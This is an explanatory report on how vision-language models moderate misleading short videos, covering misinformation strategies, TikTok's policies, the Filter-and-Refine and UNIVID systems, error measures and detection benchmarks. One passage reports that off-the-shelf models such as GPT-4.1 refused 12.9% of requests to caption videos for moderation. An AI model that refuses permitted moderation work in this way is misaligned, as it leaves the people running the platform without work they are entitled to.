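# Vision-language models as moderators of misleading short videos: accuracy, errors and consequences

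## What is a misleading short video, and what can a platform do about it?

Short videos are clips, mostly between a few seconds and a few minutes long, that people watch one after another in a feed on their phones. TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin, the Chinese platform Kuaishou and YouTube Shorts are among the largest short-video services. On all of them, a recommendation system picks most of what people see next, so a clip from an unknown account can reach a very large audience. Some of those clips are wrong about medicine, wars or elections. Platforms receive far more uploads than people can check, and they have begun to use vision-language models for part of the checking. These are AI models that take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. Many papers call them "multimodal large language models".

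Many people now get news through such feeds. In a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that social media and video networks had overtaken television news and news organisations' websites and apps as the most widely used route to news. One respondent in five uses TikTok for news and 34% use YouTube, according to the German broadcaster DW's report on the same research. The YouTube figure covers long videos as well as Shorts, so the TikTok figure is the better guide to short video. Young people are also more likely to use TikTok. The Reuters Institute found that 53% of respondents aged 18 to 24 use it for any purpose, not just news, compared with 23% of those over 55.

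### Misinformation, disinformation and intent

Researchers do not agree on what "misinformation" means. Braun, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe two main usages in *Video Misinformation Detection*, a systematic review of 51 computer science papers. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, whose vocabulary is common in the social sciences, use the word only for false information created without intent to harm, and call false information created to do harm "disinformation". The UN refugee agency uses "misinformation" for all false or inaccurate information, and "disinformation" for the part that is deliberate and malicious.

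Most papers on detection are closer to the second usage. They study whether a video is factual, not whether it is harmful or what its maker wanted, and Braun and colleagues follow them by counting anything that misleads the recipient. Leaving out intent is also practical, because a seller who invents a miracle cure and a customer who shares the clip in good faith upload the same pictures and sound. Four of the reviewed papers look for signs of intent, but they use them as a clue that a video is false, not as part of the definition.

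A misleading video is one that leaves viewers with a false belief, whatever its maker intended. Satire shows why intent is a poor test for the viewer's purposes. In *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms*, Li, Ai and Hassan (2025) point out that a parody of a news bulletin can pass for fact once somebody reshares it without its source. Some viewers then believe something untrue, even though the maker did nothing dishonest.

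### How a video misleads

Braun and colleagues extracted 87 definitions, explanations and examples from the literature that specify how the viewer is fooled. They sorted these into 11 strategies in four groups: false evidence, deceptive argument, imitation of someone trustworthy, and "cognitive bypass", their term for presentation that discourages critical thought. A checker has to look at very different things depending on the strategy.

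False evidence has received the most attention. Its simplest form is out-of-context footage, which is real footage presented as showing another event, place or time. In one example from the review, a headline about a bomb attack at Brussels airport appeared with a video filmed at a Moscow airport a few years earlier. Because the footage is unaltered, a search for tampering finds nothing. The sign to look for is a mismatch between the words and the pictures, which can be hard to spot because one airport hall looks much like another. Even a headline that reports a real attack can mislead if the footage shows a different one.

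To make footage fit a false claim more closely, a video's maker can edit it, for instance to make the moon look larger than it is, or generate some or all of it with AI. Both methods can leave artifacts in the file, although these are becoming a less reliable sign as AI-generated video improves. Staging a scene leaves no such artifacts, because the camera recorded what was in front of it. In one kind of staged vaccine video, people appear with metal objects stuck to their arms, supposedly because the vaccine is magnetic. The only clues are physical, such as an inconsistency in the scene or a hint of acting.

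Deceptive argument works mainly through what people say or write in the video, and it comes in three forms:

- Wrong facts. A speaker asserts that vaccines harm people and builds a case on that. Speech, caption and pictures may all agree with one another, so the checker has to compare the claim with outside sources.
- One-sided facts. Each statement is true, but the selection is not fair. A clip that listed a drug's side effects and left out how rarely they occur would pass a line-by-line fact-check. To object to it, a checker must know what is missing.
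- A wrong conclusion from right facts. Often the speaker treats a correlation as a cause: a man took a supplement, he recovered, and so the supplement cured him. Checking the facts does not help, because the fault is in the reasoning.

An imitation video uses someone else's credibility to mislead viewers. A maker may splice false statements about Covid-19 or climate change into footage of a political leader's speech, or a look-alike may play a well-known talk show host. Dubbing leaves digital artifacts, but a checker has to identify a look-alike by comparing their face and behaviour with the real person's. Only one paper in the review covers imitation, and it concerns imitation of people. Li and colleagues describe similar imitation of news outlets, in which a maker uses falsified branding, voiceovers or on-screen graphics to pass a clip off as a broadcaster's work.

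Cognitive bypass covers emotional portrayal and merely apparent proof. The standard example of emotional portrayal is emotionally charged background music. As an example of apparent proof, the review cites a title announcing that a public figure gave a speech to college freshmen, above a video in which no freshmen are visible. Viewers may trust the title because it comes with a video, even though the video doesn't support the claim. A checker can find that mismatch by comparing the title with the footage. Emotional tone is a weaker clue. Many detectors rely on it, but one of the studies in the review found no correlation between sentiment and misinformation.

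None of these traces proves that a video misleads, because ordinary creators routinely cut, splice and add music too. One team in the review attributed a drop in its model's ability to locate the manipulated part of a video to training labels that did not separate misleading from harmless splicing. Wrong facts, selective facts and bad reasoning may leave no trace in the file. Most test collections label a video only as real or fake, so it is hard to say how well detectors detect each strategy. Research on short clips is also thin. Of the 296 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 27% looked at short-form video, while nearly half dealt with longer videos on YouTube.

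### What a platform can do

Removal is only one of the available responses. In TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, the company describes a range of them, and for misinformation the main ones are these:

- Remove the video. TikTok notifies the uploader, gives a reason and puts a strike on the account. Strikes expire after 90 days, but enough of them can lead to a permanent ban.
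- Exclude it from recommendation. The video stays online, but TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed, the stream of suggested clips that opens with the app, and may make it harder to find in search.
- Label it. TikTok may add a warning, or prompt users to pause before they share something that nobody has confirmed.
- Send it to a person. According to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, moderators look the claim up in a database of earlier fact-checks and pass new or borderline claims to outside fact-checkers. The video can stay out of the feed while they work.
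- Leave it alone.

TikTok's automated systems examine each video before it is published. If they find no violation, the video goes up. If they find a possible violation, they remove the video when their confidence is high and otherwise pass it to the safety team. If a video later gets many views, TikTok may send it to a moderator for another review.

In the filing, TikTok says it uses automatic removal for clear-cut violations, such as those involving nudity or youth safety, and specialised moderators for misinformation. Multimodal models help these moderators by extracting the claims from a video. But the company also removes videos for misinformation with no person involved. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, concerns a video posted on 18 May 2026. TikTok removed it the same day in all 27 EU countries,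 Liechtenstein and Norway, citing its misinformation rule. It reported that it had detected the violation by automated means and that the decision was fully automated. An outsider cannot tell from the entry what the video showed or whether TikTok was right to remove it.

### False and against the rules

TikTok does not ban false videos as such. The rules that it attached to the TikTok filing, in force from September 2025, prohibit misinformation that could cause "significant harm to individuals or society", whatever the intent of the person posting it. Significant harm means serious injury or death, severe psychological harm, large-scale property damage, or damage to society such as the undermining of its basic institutions. The prohibited examples include:

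- footage of a past crisis that somebody presents as recent
- promotion of unproven treatments that may be fatal
- denial that climate change exists
- conspiracy theories with a violent call to action.

A lower tier covers misinformation that may do moderate harm, which TikTok leaves online but stops recommending. Examples include a false claim about treating the common cold, a video of a concert crowd that the uploader calls a political protest, and the selective use of scientific data to support a conclusion that the study contradicts. TikTok allows personal opinions and stories about people's own medical experiences, as long as they do not promote harmful misinformation. It also allows documentary or educational videos that report on false claims or condemn them.

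A platform may treat two videos differently even if they deceive in the same way. Old footage of an attack presented as today's news and concert footage presented as a protest are both out of context, but TikTok prohibits the first, because it could cause panic, and only withholds the second from recommendation. TikTok also keeps unverified claims about a crisis out of the feed, and some of those will turn out to be true, so a restricted video is not necessarily false.

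An earlier version of the rules, TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), stated this more bluntly, excluding "simply inaccurate information and myths" from the definition of significant harm. The newest version took effect on 24 September 2026. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of platform terms, detected changes to the rules on regulated goods but none to those on misinformation.

A vision-language model's correct verdict on whether a video is true is therefore only part of moderation. A person or a model must also estimate how much harm the falsehood could do. A platform's count of videos removed for misinformation leaves out the false videos that it allowed or only demoted, so it can't be used as a measure of how many misleading videos are on the service.

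### Wrongful actions, missed videos and how to count them

A moderation system can remove, demote or label a video that did not deserve it (a wrongful action, or false positive), or it can fail to act on a misleading video (a missed video, or false negative).

Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes what looks like a wrongful action. TikTok removed a video in which one of the British charity's fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, and then rejected the appeal. TikTok cited violent and criminal behaviour, so if Full Fact describes the video fairly, the mistake was in applying that rule rather than the misinformation policy. The Irish news site Gript reported a case of a missed video. TikTok had decided to leave up a clip calling climate change a "hoax", but in July 2025 User Rights, a dispute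 body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, overturned that decision and found that the clip broke TikTok's misinformation policy.

Researchers measure how often a system fails by comparing its decisions with the correct answers over many videos. As an invented example, suppose a system examines 1,000 videos, 100 of which are misleading.

| | Misleading | Not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
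| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system wrongly flagged 40 videos and missed 20 misleading ones. Its precision, the share of flagged videos that are misleading, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of misleading videos that it flagged, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. Accuracy is much higher than the other two because most of the videos are not misleading, and even a system that flagged nothing would reach 90%. The share of misleading videos among all uploads, here 10%, is called the base rate.

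Many systems give each video a score and act only when the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the same system might flag 60 videos, 54 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 54%, leaving 46 misleading videos untouched instead of 20. The better setting depends on what happens to a flagged video. If the platform removes it at once, a low threshold means that many uploaders lose videos they should have kept. If a moderator reviews it first, the same threshold mainly adds to staff workload, provided that the moderator judges correctly. TikTok removes a video automatically when confidence is high and sends doubtful ones to its safety team, which works like having two thresholds, with the higher one for removal.

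## How does a vision-language model judge every video a platform receives?

TikTok checks every upload automatically before publishing it, but a large vision-language model does not have to process each one. Such models are expensive to run, and busy platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, according to *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how a team at TikTok combined a large model with a small one to keep the cost down. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok and Douyin. Both systems look for all kinds of rule-breaking videos, and most of the published results do not report misinformation separately.

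### From video to prompt

In a hypothetical 60-second clip, a woman in a white coat stands in a kitchen, holds up a cup of herbal tea and says that it cures diabetes. Large on-screen text repeats the claim. Small print reading "this is satire" appears for one second.

The model receives still images, which software picks from the video at even intervals. UNIVID caps the number of frames, but Yang and colleagues do not disclose the cap. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a study of what the app shows to users of different ages and countries, used eight frames per video. In a separate test, two models that accept video files, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, received the complete file. The other two models in the study could take only text and still frames.

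A vision encoder turns each frame into lists of numbers that represent the frame's contents. A projector then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, so the model can process pictures and text as one sequence.

Other programs prepare the text. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and optical character recognition extracts the on-screen text. UNIVID-Lite, the part of ByteDance's system that makes the decisions, receives the frames together with six text fields. For the tea clip they might look like this:

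| Field | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Region | United Kingdom |
| Title | Throw away your insulin |
| User nickname | Dr Leaf |
| Transcript | "Drink this for ten days and your diabetes is gone" |
| On-screen text | CURED IN 10 DAYS |
| Profile text | New sketches every Friday |

The transcript includes the woman's words but not her tone of voice or the background music, which a separate audio-visual model at TikTok processes as audio. The prompt does not include views, likes or comments, and its only information about the account is the nickname and profile text.

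An instruction to indicate the severity of any "inappropriate, disruptive, or harmful content" follows these fields. The prompt does not include an instruction to judge whether the woman's claim is true. The model replies in a fixed format, with either "Approve" or "Violation" and the name of the policy that the video breaks. The policies are not in the prompt. ByteDance fine-tuned UNIVID-Lite on a million videos that people had already labelled, and the model learned from them what counts as a violation.

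### What frame sampling leaves out

Suppose the software takes one frame every two seconds, which gives 30 frames for the tea clip. The satire notice stays on screen for one second, so if it is equally likely to appear at any point between two sampled frames, the model has a 50% chance of missing it.

If a notice lasts *d* seconds and frames are *T* seconds apart, the chance that a frame captures it is *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is no greater than *T*. With eight frames in 60 seconds, the gap is 7.5 seconds, so the model misses a one-second notice 87% of the time. Only a notice that stays on screen for at least 7.5 seconds is certain to appear in a frame.

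The model may still judge a video correctly if it misses a notice, because it may get the same information in another way. The profile text in the example hints at comedy, and a more careful uploader would have put "parody" in the title. Text recognition could also detect the notice, but only if that program reads more frames than the model receives, and Yang and colleagues do not say whether it does.

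They acknowledge that uploaders could evade the system by putting forbidden content in a single frame, which the software may not select. At 30 frames a second, sampling every two seconds selects one frame in 60. This trick probably matters more for shocking images than for misinformation, because few viewers could absorb a false claim in a thirtieth of a second. For misleading videos, the greater risk is that the sampled frames include the claim but not its context. Sampling more frames would help, but each one adds computation and delay.

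### From an answer to a score

A bare "yes" or "no" would tell the platform nothing about borderline cases. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model to answer with a single word, Yes or No, and then used the scores behind the answer. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The team takes the logits for Yes and No, ignores all the others, and converts the two into probabilities with a function called softmax:

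p(Yes) = e^(logit of Yes) / (e^(logit of Yes) + e^(logit of No))

The exponentials make both numbers positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1. If the tea clip's logits are 2.0 for Yes and 0.5 for No, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the probability of Yes is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

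The platform then compares this number with its thresholds. If it automatically removes videos at 0.90 or above and sends those between 0.60 and 0.90 to a human moderator, the tea clip will go to a moderator. The platform would remove the clip automatically only if the gap between the logits grew from 1.5 to about 2.2. The platform can change a threshold in a moment, without retraining the model.

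Softmax alone does not ensure that 82% of videos with a score of 0.82 break the rules. The platform has to compare the scores with human decisions on many videos and adjust them if they don't match.

The wording of the prompt made only a small difference. The team tried four prompts and got the best results by asking separately whether the video showed a particular problem and whether the platform should act on it. A version that also defined the problem did slightly worse. The team had already trained the model on labelled examples, which may explain why the definition didn't help.

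### Filter-and-Refine: a cheap model first

Wang and colleagues run their large model, the ranker, on only 2.5% of video traffic. A small model, the router, first compares each new video with a bank of "seed videos" that represent known kinds of violation, and sends the ranker only those that resemble a seed. The router compares videos using embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two videos have similar content.

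Annotators pick some seeds, choosing especially clear cases. A clustering program picks others by grouping similar violations and selecting videos near the centre of each group. If a new kind of violation appears, the platform can add a few seeds without training a new router.

This works well for a false claim that circulates in many similar clips. If the bank already contains examples of miracle cures, the tea video will probably reach the ranker. But the first video with a new rumour about last night's explosion may not resemble any seed, in which case the large model never processes it, even if it would have judged the video correctly. The paper says that the router keeps recall high but gives no figure, and it acknowledges that the system can miss violations at this stage.

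The ranker follows the design of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with Mistral-7B as its language component. The team fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, video captions and moderation decisions. Training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

For the test, annotators labelled 50,000 videos drawn at random from those that the router had passed on. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

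F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are. A system with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 73%. Wang and colleagues report the best F1 that each model reached at any threshold:

| Model | Best F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Older video classifier | 36.8 |
| LLaVA without further training | 31.3 |
| LLaVA trained further on captions | 36.7 |
| LLaVA fine-tuned for moderation | 61.3 |

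The general-purpose model did worse than the older classifier until TikTok fine-tuned it on the platform's own moderation decisions, so the gain came from fine-tuning and not just from using a vision-language model. An F1 of 61.3% could mean that precision and recall are both about 61%, in which case roughly four in ten flags are wrong and the model misses roughly four in ten violations. It could also mean 80% precision and 50% recall. Either way, the score leaves out violations the router missed, because the test set contained only videos that had passed the router.

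TikTok also tested the cascade on live traffic, across 12 kinds of violation. Automatic actions rose by 41% on average, and by 22% to 66% for individual kinds. The team also reports a 19% improvement in precision, the share of actions that were correct, so the increase doesn't appear to come from a more careless system. If both figures compare the cascade with the same earlier system, the number of correct actions rose by more than 41%. The paper doesn't name the 12 kinds of violation, so it is unclear whether misinformation was among them.

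Wang and colleagues report that the cascade needs 1.5% of the computation that the large model would need for all traffic. They do not explain how this can be lower than the 2.5% of videos that reach the ranker. On either figure, running the large model on every video would take at least 40 times as much computation. The effect of a cascade and its thresholds on the number of mistakes across a whole platform has to be calculated separately.

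### UNIVID: a written description of every video

ByteDance's newer system runs a vision-language model on all traffic. The model first writes a description for other components to use, rather than giving a verdict straight away. Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for this design. A moderator can read the caption to see what the system found, which is impossible with a bare score. One captioning model can also replace many specialised classifiers, and they report that UNIVID replaced more than 1,000.

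A video passes through the system in these steps:

1. The captioning model, UNIVID-7B, writes a paragraph of up to 150 words about the people, actions and setting. Its instructions also ask for details that may violate platform policy.
2. A risk filter combines the caption with the title, the on-screen text and scores from small policy-specific models. It has a separate threshold for each policy, and only videos above a threshold go further.
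3. UNIVID-Lite, a smaller model with about a billion parameters, receives the frames and the six text fields and decides between approval and violation.
4. A variant called UNIVID-RAG looks for violations that UNIVID-Lite missed. It searches a database of about 100,000 past violations for the three whose descriptions most resemble the new caption, and adds them to the prompt as precedents.

ByteDance taught the captioner what matters for policy using captions drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Trained annotators corrected factual errors in the drafts, added missing details and linked each violation to a specific rule. Off-the-shelf commercial models were less suitable because their safety training can stop them from describing material that a moderator needs to know about. In ByteDance's test, GPT-4.1 refused in 12.9% of cases, returning empty captions.

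In a simulation, retrieving past cases raised the share of otherwise missed violations that the system caught from 51.1% to 53.6%, but precision fell from 85.4% to 78.3%. Lower precision is easier to accept where people check the additional flags than where removal is automatic.

#### What it costs

Yang and colleagues estimate that UNIVID costs about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1, both commercial models from 2025. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would pay about $18,000 a day for UNIVID, $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro or $483,000 for GPT-4.1. UNIVID's lower cost makes it practical to caption every video.

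The $180 probably does not cover the whole system. One H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, handles 5.7 requests a second, so if each video needs one request, a million videos take about 49 processor-hours. That is roughly $3.70 an hour, a plausible price for the processor alone, which leaves little or nothing for speech recognition, the later decision models or human review.

#### Leakage and "overkill"

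The paper's headline results are drops in two error rates, view-weighted leakage (from 0.255% to 0.146%) and "overkill" (from 35.4% to 22.3%). Both rates cover all violations and come from a simulated evaluation, not from a measurement of what happened to users' videos.

Leakage means violations that the system misses. When it is weighted by views, a missed video with a million views counts for far more than one that nobody watched. This is a sensible measure of exposure, but it gives little information about how many violating videos stay online.

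The paper does not define overkill precisely, but it evidently means action against harmless videos. It could be the share of flagged videos that are harmless, or the share of harmless videos that the system flags. The second reading hardly fits, because the system appears to flag only about 1.3% to 1.5% of traffic, judging by the paper's other figures. If the first reading is right, more than one in five of the new system's flags are wrong, down from more than one in three before.

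Yang and colleagues also report that the precision of ByteDance's main moderation system rose from 35.9% to 75.6% in live traffic after the company launched the new risk filter. ByteDance will not release the model, its code or its training data, partly to keep people from learning how to evade it, so outside researchers cannot check these results.

### The weak result on misinformation

To compare captioning models, ByteDance built a test called CapBench from 17,210 videos, of which 11,476 break the company's rules. An existing test from Kuaishou's KuaiMod project was less suitable because it covers only Chinese content and hides faces. For each CapBench video, people refined a reference caption, and Gemini 2.5 Pro split it into separate events, such as three men riding on one motorcycle. Gemini then checked which of those events also appeared in the caption from the model being tested.

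The resulting "recall" is the share of violating events that a caption mentions, so it doesn't measure what share of violating videos a platform would catch. UNIVID-7B's recall was 54.3% across all violations, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.1% and well above GPT-4.1's 36.1%.

The order changes in the "integrity" category, which combines harmful misinformation with deceptive behaviour:

| Model | Recall, all violations (%) | Recall, integrity (%) |
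|---|---|---|
| UNIVID-7B | 54.3 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 67.5 |

Yang and colleagues write that UNIVID beats GPT-4.1 in every category, but their results contradict this. Integrity is the smallest category, with 624 samples, compared with 4,656 for dangerous and regulated activities. If each sample were a single yes-or-no item, chance could move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, far less than UNIVID's 17-point deficit against Gemini. But Gemini scored its own captions as well as its competitors', which may have favoured it. The paper does not report misinformation separately from deceptive behaviour, so the result is only a rough indication of how UNIVID handles misleading videos.

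### Describing a video and knowing whether it is true

A perfect caption of the tea clip would describe a woman in a white coat presenting herbal tea as a cure for diabetes. To judge whether the tea cures diabetes, the model needs knowledge from outside the clip, either from its training or from material that the platform adds to the prompt. Training may be enough for an old and widely debunked claim, but it can't cover an event that happened this morning.

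Out-of-context footage is even harder to judge. An accurate caption for the Moscow footage under the Brussels headline would have mentioned an airport hall and the headline, but it would not have revealed that the hall was in another country. A better camera angle or a higher frame rate would not necessarily help, because the missing information is where the footage came from.

Several features of UNIVID favour the detection of violations that are visible as actions. In CapBench, the captioning prompt refers only to sampled frames, so a false statement in the soundtrack can reach the caption only if it also appears on screen or can be inferred from the pictures. The rules for extracting events require each one to include "an action or motion", which suits dangerous driving better than a calm, false statement about insulin. The paper's list of inputs to the risk filter also omits the transcript.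 If the filter does work without it, a video of someone making a false claim in front of a plain wall may look harmless at that stage and so never reach UNIVID-Lite, which does receive the transcript.

The database of past violations does not solve this, because it records which earlier videos broke the rules and why, rather than evidence about the world. If a doctor held up the same tea to warn against it, the video could get a similar caption and retrieve the same precedents as the video of the woman who sells it. UNIVID-Lite would then have to use what the two people say to distinguish the videos.

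Captions can still help a platform find new copies of a claim that fact-checkers have already rejected, and they can show a moderator what a video is about. But a system that flags the tea clip because it resembles earlier miracle-cure videos has not checked whether the claim about the tea is true.

### What YouTube and Meta disclose

YouTube and Meta publish more about the results of moderation than about the models they use for it. According to YouTube's *AI*, a page on its website, classifiers detect possible violations and reviewers confirm them. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's disinformation code, adds that machine learning finds content similar to what the company has already removed, including harmful misinformation. YouTube may act on this content automatically if the similarity gives it high confidence. The filing does not specify whether any of these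 systems is a vision-language model, how accurate they are on misinformation, or what they cost.

Google, which owns YouTube, uses or has tested language models on related tasks, but these examples don't show how YouTube judges an uploaded video. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced a visual language model called Flamingo that writes descriptions of new Shorts from their first frames to improve search results. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* credits tools built on its Gemini models with helping to catch over 99% of rule-breaking ads in 2025 before anyone saw them. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Google researchers tested language models on text moderation, using 50,000 comments, some of which contained election misinformation. When a model highlighted relevant passages for human reviewers, the reviewers'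 precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would move enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently beats current methods. In early tests, a system for detecting sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also gives results for scams and impersonation, but none for misinformation, and it does not describe the models' design or cost.

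Both companies publish figures that look comparable to UNIVID's. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam, so it is similar to view-weighted leakage. YouTube estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of views. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts the worldwide rate at 0.10% to 0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14% to 0.15% in the second. The second range happens to include UNIVID's 0.146%, but the two companies enforce different rules. Even on a single platform, the rate can rise without any decline in detection. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in 2025 to stricter rules on gambling.

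Meta is clearer than ByteDance about wrongful actions. It reports precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover all violations, in posts as well as videos, and decisions by both people and machines.

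These figures also show why the definition of overkill matters. At 91% precision, about 9% of Facebook's enforcement actions are wrong. Yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of all content.

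For YouTube, Google's report contains no equivalent of Meta's precision figure. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Google reports 88% accuracy for automated decisions on Google Maps, based on human checks of a random sample. For YouTube, it uses the violative view rate to indicate how well its systems work, which does not count videos removed by mistake.

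## How accurate are the models in tests, and what do the scores measure?

Platforms publish very little about how well their models recognise misinformation, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from academic tests. Researchers collect videos about stories that fact-checkers have already examined, and count how often a model gives the right answer. The best fine-tuned models get about nine in ten right. General models from 2023 to 2025, used without further training, did much worse. Specialised detectors lose much of their accuracy on videos from a collection they weren't trained on.

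### How researchers built the test sets

FakeSV is the main Chinese test set. To build it, Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) started with 99,970 articles from official fact-checking sites and kept those that mentioned a video. They condensed these into 854 descriptions of news events and used them as search terms on Douyin and Kuaishou. Nine postgraduates then labelled 11,603 clips, all under five minutes long. They called a clip fake if it contained misinformation that a fact-check had debunked, and real only if they could find an official news report of the same event.

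In a trial, the annotators' agreement reached 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The labelling took about 85 hours. If that is the total for all nine annotators, they spent an average of 26 seconds on each clip, less than the 40-second average length of clips in the final set. If each annotator worked 85 hours, they spent an average of nearly four minutes on each clip.

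The team discarded clips that made no checkable claim, lacked evidence or caused disagreement. It also put 1,884 clips that debunk a false story in a separate class, which the usual real-or-fake test leaves out. Both choices make the test easier than moderation, where a platform has to deal with a video of a doctor holding up herbal tea to warn against it as well as a video of a woman selling it.

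FakeTT is a similar collection in English. It contains TikTok videos about events covered by the American fact-checking site Snopes (Li, Chiam and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos*).

*From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildFakeBench, the newest and largest of the three. The researchers built it around events checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, and a Chinese rumour-refuting platform. They took 2,393 of its videos from FMNV, an earlier collection of news videos published by media outlets. At least three annotators had to agree unanimously on each label. The annotators also assigned every misleading video to one of ten types of deception.

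| Test set | Misleading | Real | Platforms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeSV | 1,827 | 1,827 | Douyin, Kuaishou | 2017–2022 |
| FakeTT | 1,172 | 819 | TikTok | 2019–2024 |
| WildFakeBench | 4,122 | 5,985 | Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili, YouTube, Instagram | 2017–2025 |

### Scores with and without fine-tuning

In *FakeSV-VLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared general models with detectors trained for the task. They gave each general model eight frames, the video's description and the name of the news event, and asked it to answer "real" or "fake". The table shows their results, along with scores for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, from *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The dates in the table are those of the models or of the papers that introduced them.

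| System | Date | Trained on the test set's training videos? | FakeSV accuracy (%) | FakeTT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | No | 69.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | No | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2024 | No | 64.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | No | 64.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | No | 70.3 | 49.2 |
| BERT, text only | 2019 | Yes | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| SV-FEND | 2022 | Yes | 80.8 | 77.3 |
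| FakingRecipe | 2024 | Yes | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| ExMRD | 2025 | Yes | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| InternVL2.5, fine-tuned | 2025 | Yes | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| FakeSV-VLM | 2025 | Yes | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Same answer for every video | – | – | 56.1 | 66.9 |

The last row is calculated from the detailed results in the two papers. These imply that the FakeTT test set has 200 real videos and 99 fake ones, so a program that always answered "real" would score 66.9%. None of the five general models scored that high, because they answered "fake" too often. GPT-4V, for example, caught 88% of the fakes but also flagged 57% of the real videos. Its scores seem to cover only part of each test set, because the percentages do not work out to whole numbers of videos in the full sets. On FakeSV, all five models scored higher than a program that always gave the same answer would.

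FakeTT is 59% fake overall, but its test portion is only 33% fake. Researchers usually split these collections by date, using the oldest 70% of videos for training, the next 15% for choosing settings and the newest 15% for testing. The mix of real and fake videos therefore changed between training and testing.

The general models' scores are out of date and do not show how well a model released in 2026 would do. A newer model could also score higher on FakeTT without being any better at judging a new story. All the videos in FakeTT date from March 2024 or earlier, so the newer model's training data may include the fact-checks, and it could answer correctly by recalling them.

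#### What fine-tuning added

FakeSV-VLM is a version of InternVL2.5, an open vision-language model, with extra components for detecting fake short videos. The developers add 32 "artifact tokens" to the model's input. These tokens are lists of numbers that training adjusts to pick up signs of manipulation. One component is trained to separate real videos from fake ones, and another to identify whether the false part is the video, the text or both. A further training step improves the model's ability to detect when pictures and text describe different events.

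Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised InternVL2.5's accuracy on FakeTT from 46.8% to 86.6%. The extra components added only 2.7 points, or eight more correct answers in a test of 299 videos. Chance alone could move a score near 89% by about 3.5 points in either direction, so it could explain the gain from the extra components but not the gain from fine-tuning.

The FakeSV-VLM paper includes a table of the system's correct and incorrect answers for each class. The other results imply that the smaller class is the fakes. If so, the system caught 84 of 99 fake videos (85% recall) and wrongly flagged 17 of 200 real ones, giving a precision of 83%. A third of the videos in this test are fake, and precision would fall if fakes were rarer.

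### Learning the event instead of the deception

*Nip Rumors in the Bud* (Lang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that either fake or real videos outnumber the other kind by more than four to one in 85.5% of FakeSV's news events and 79.0% of FakeTT's. This is partly due to small numbers, since FakeSV has only about five videos per event and an event with one video can have only one label. Even so, the imbalance gives a model a shortcut. For example, FakeTT includes a false report that the actor Tom Selleck died in December 2022. A model that has learned to label this story fake can be right about new clips of it without finding anything wrong in them.

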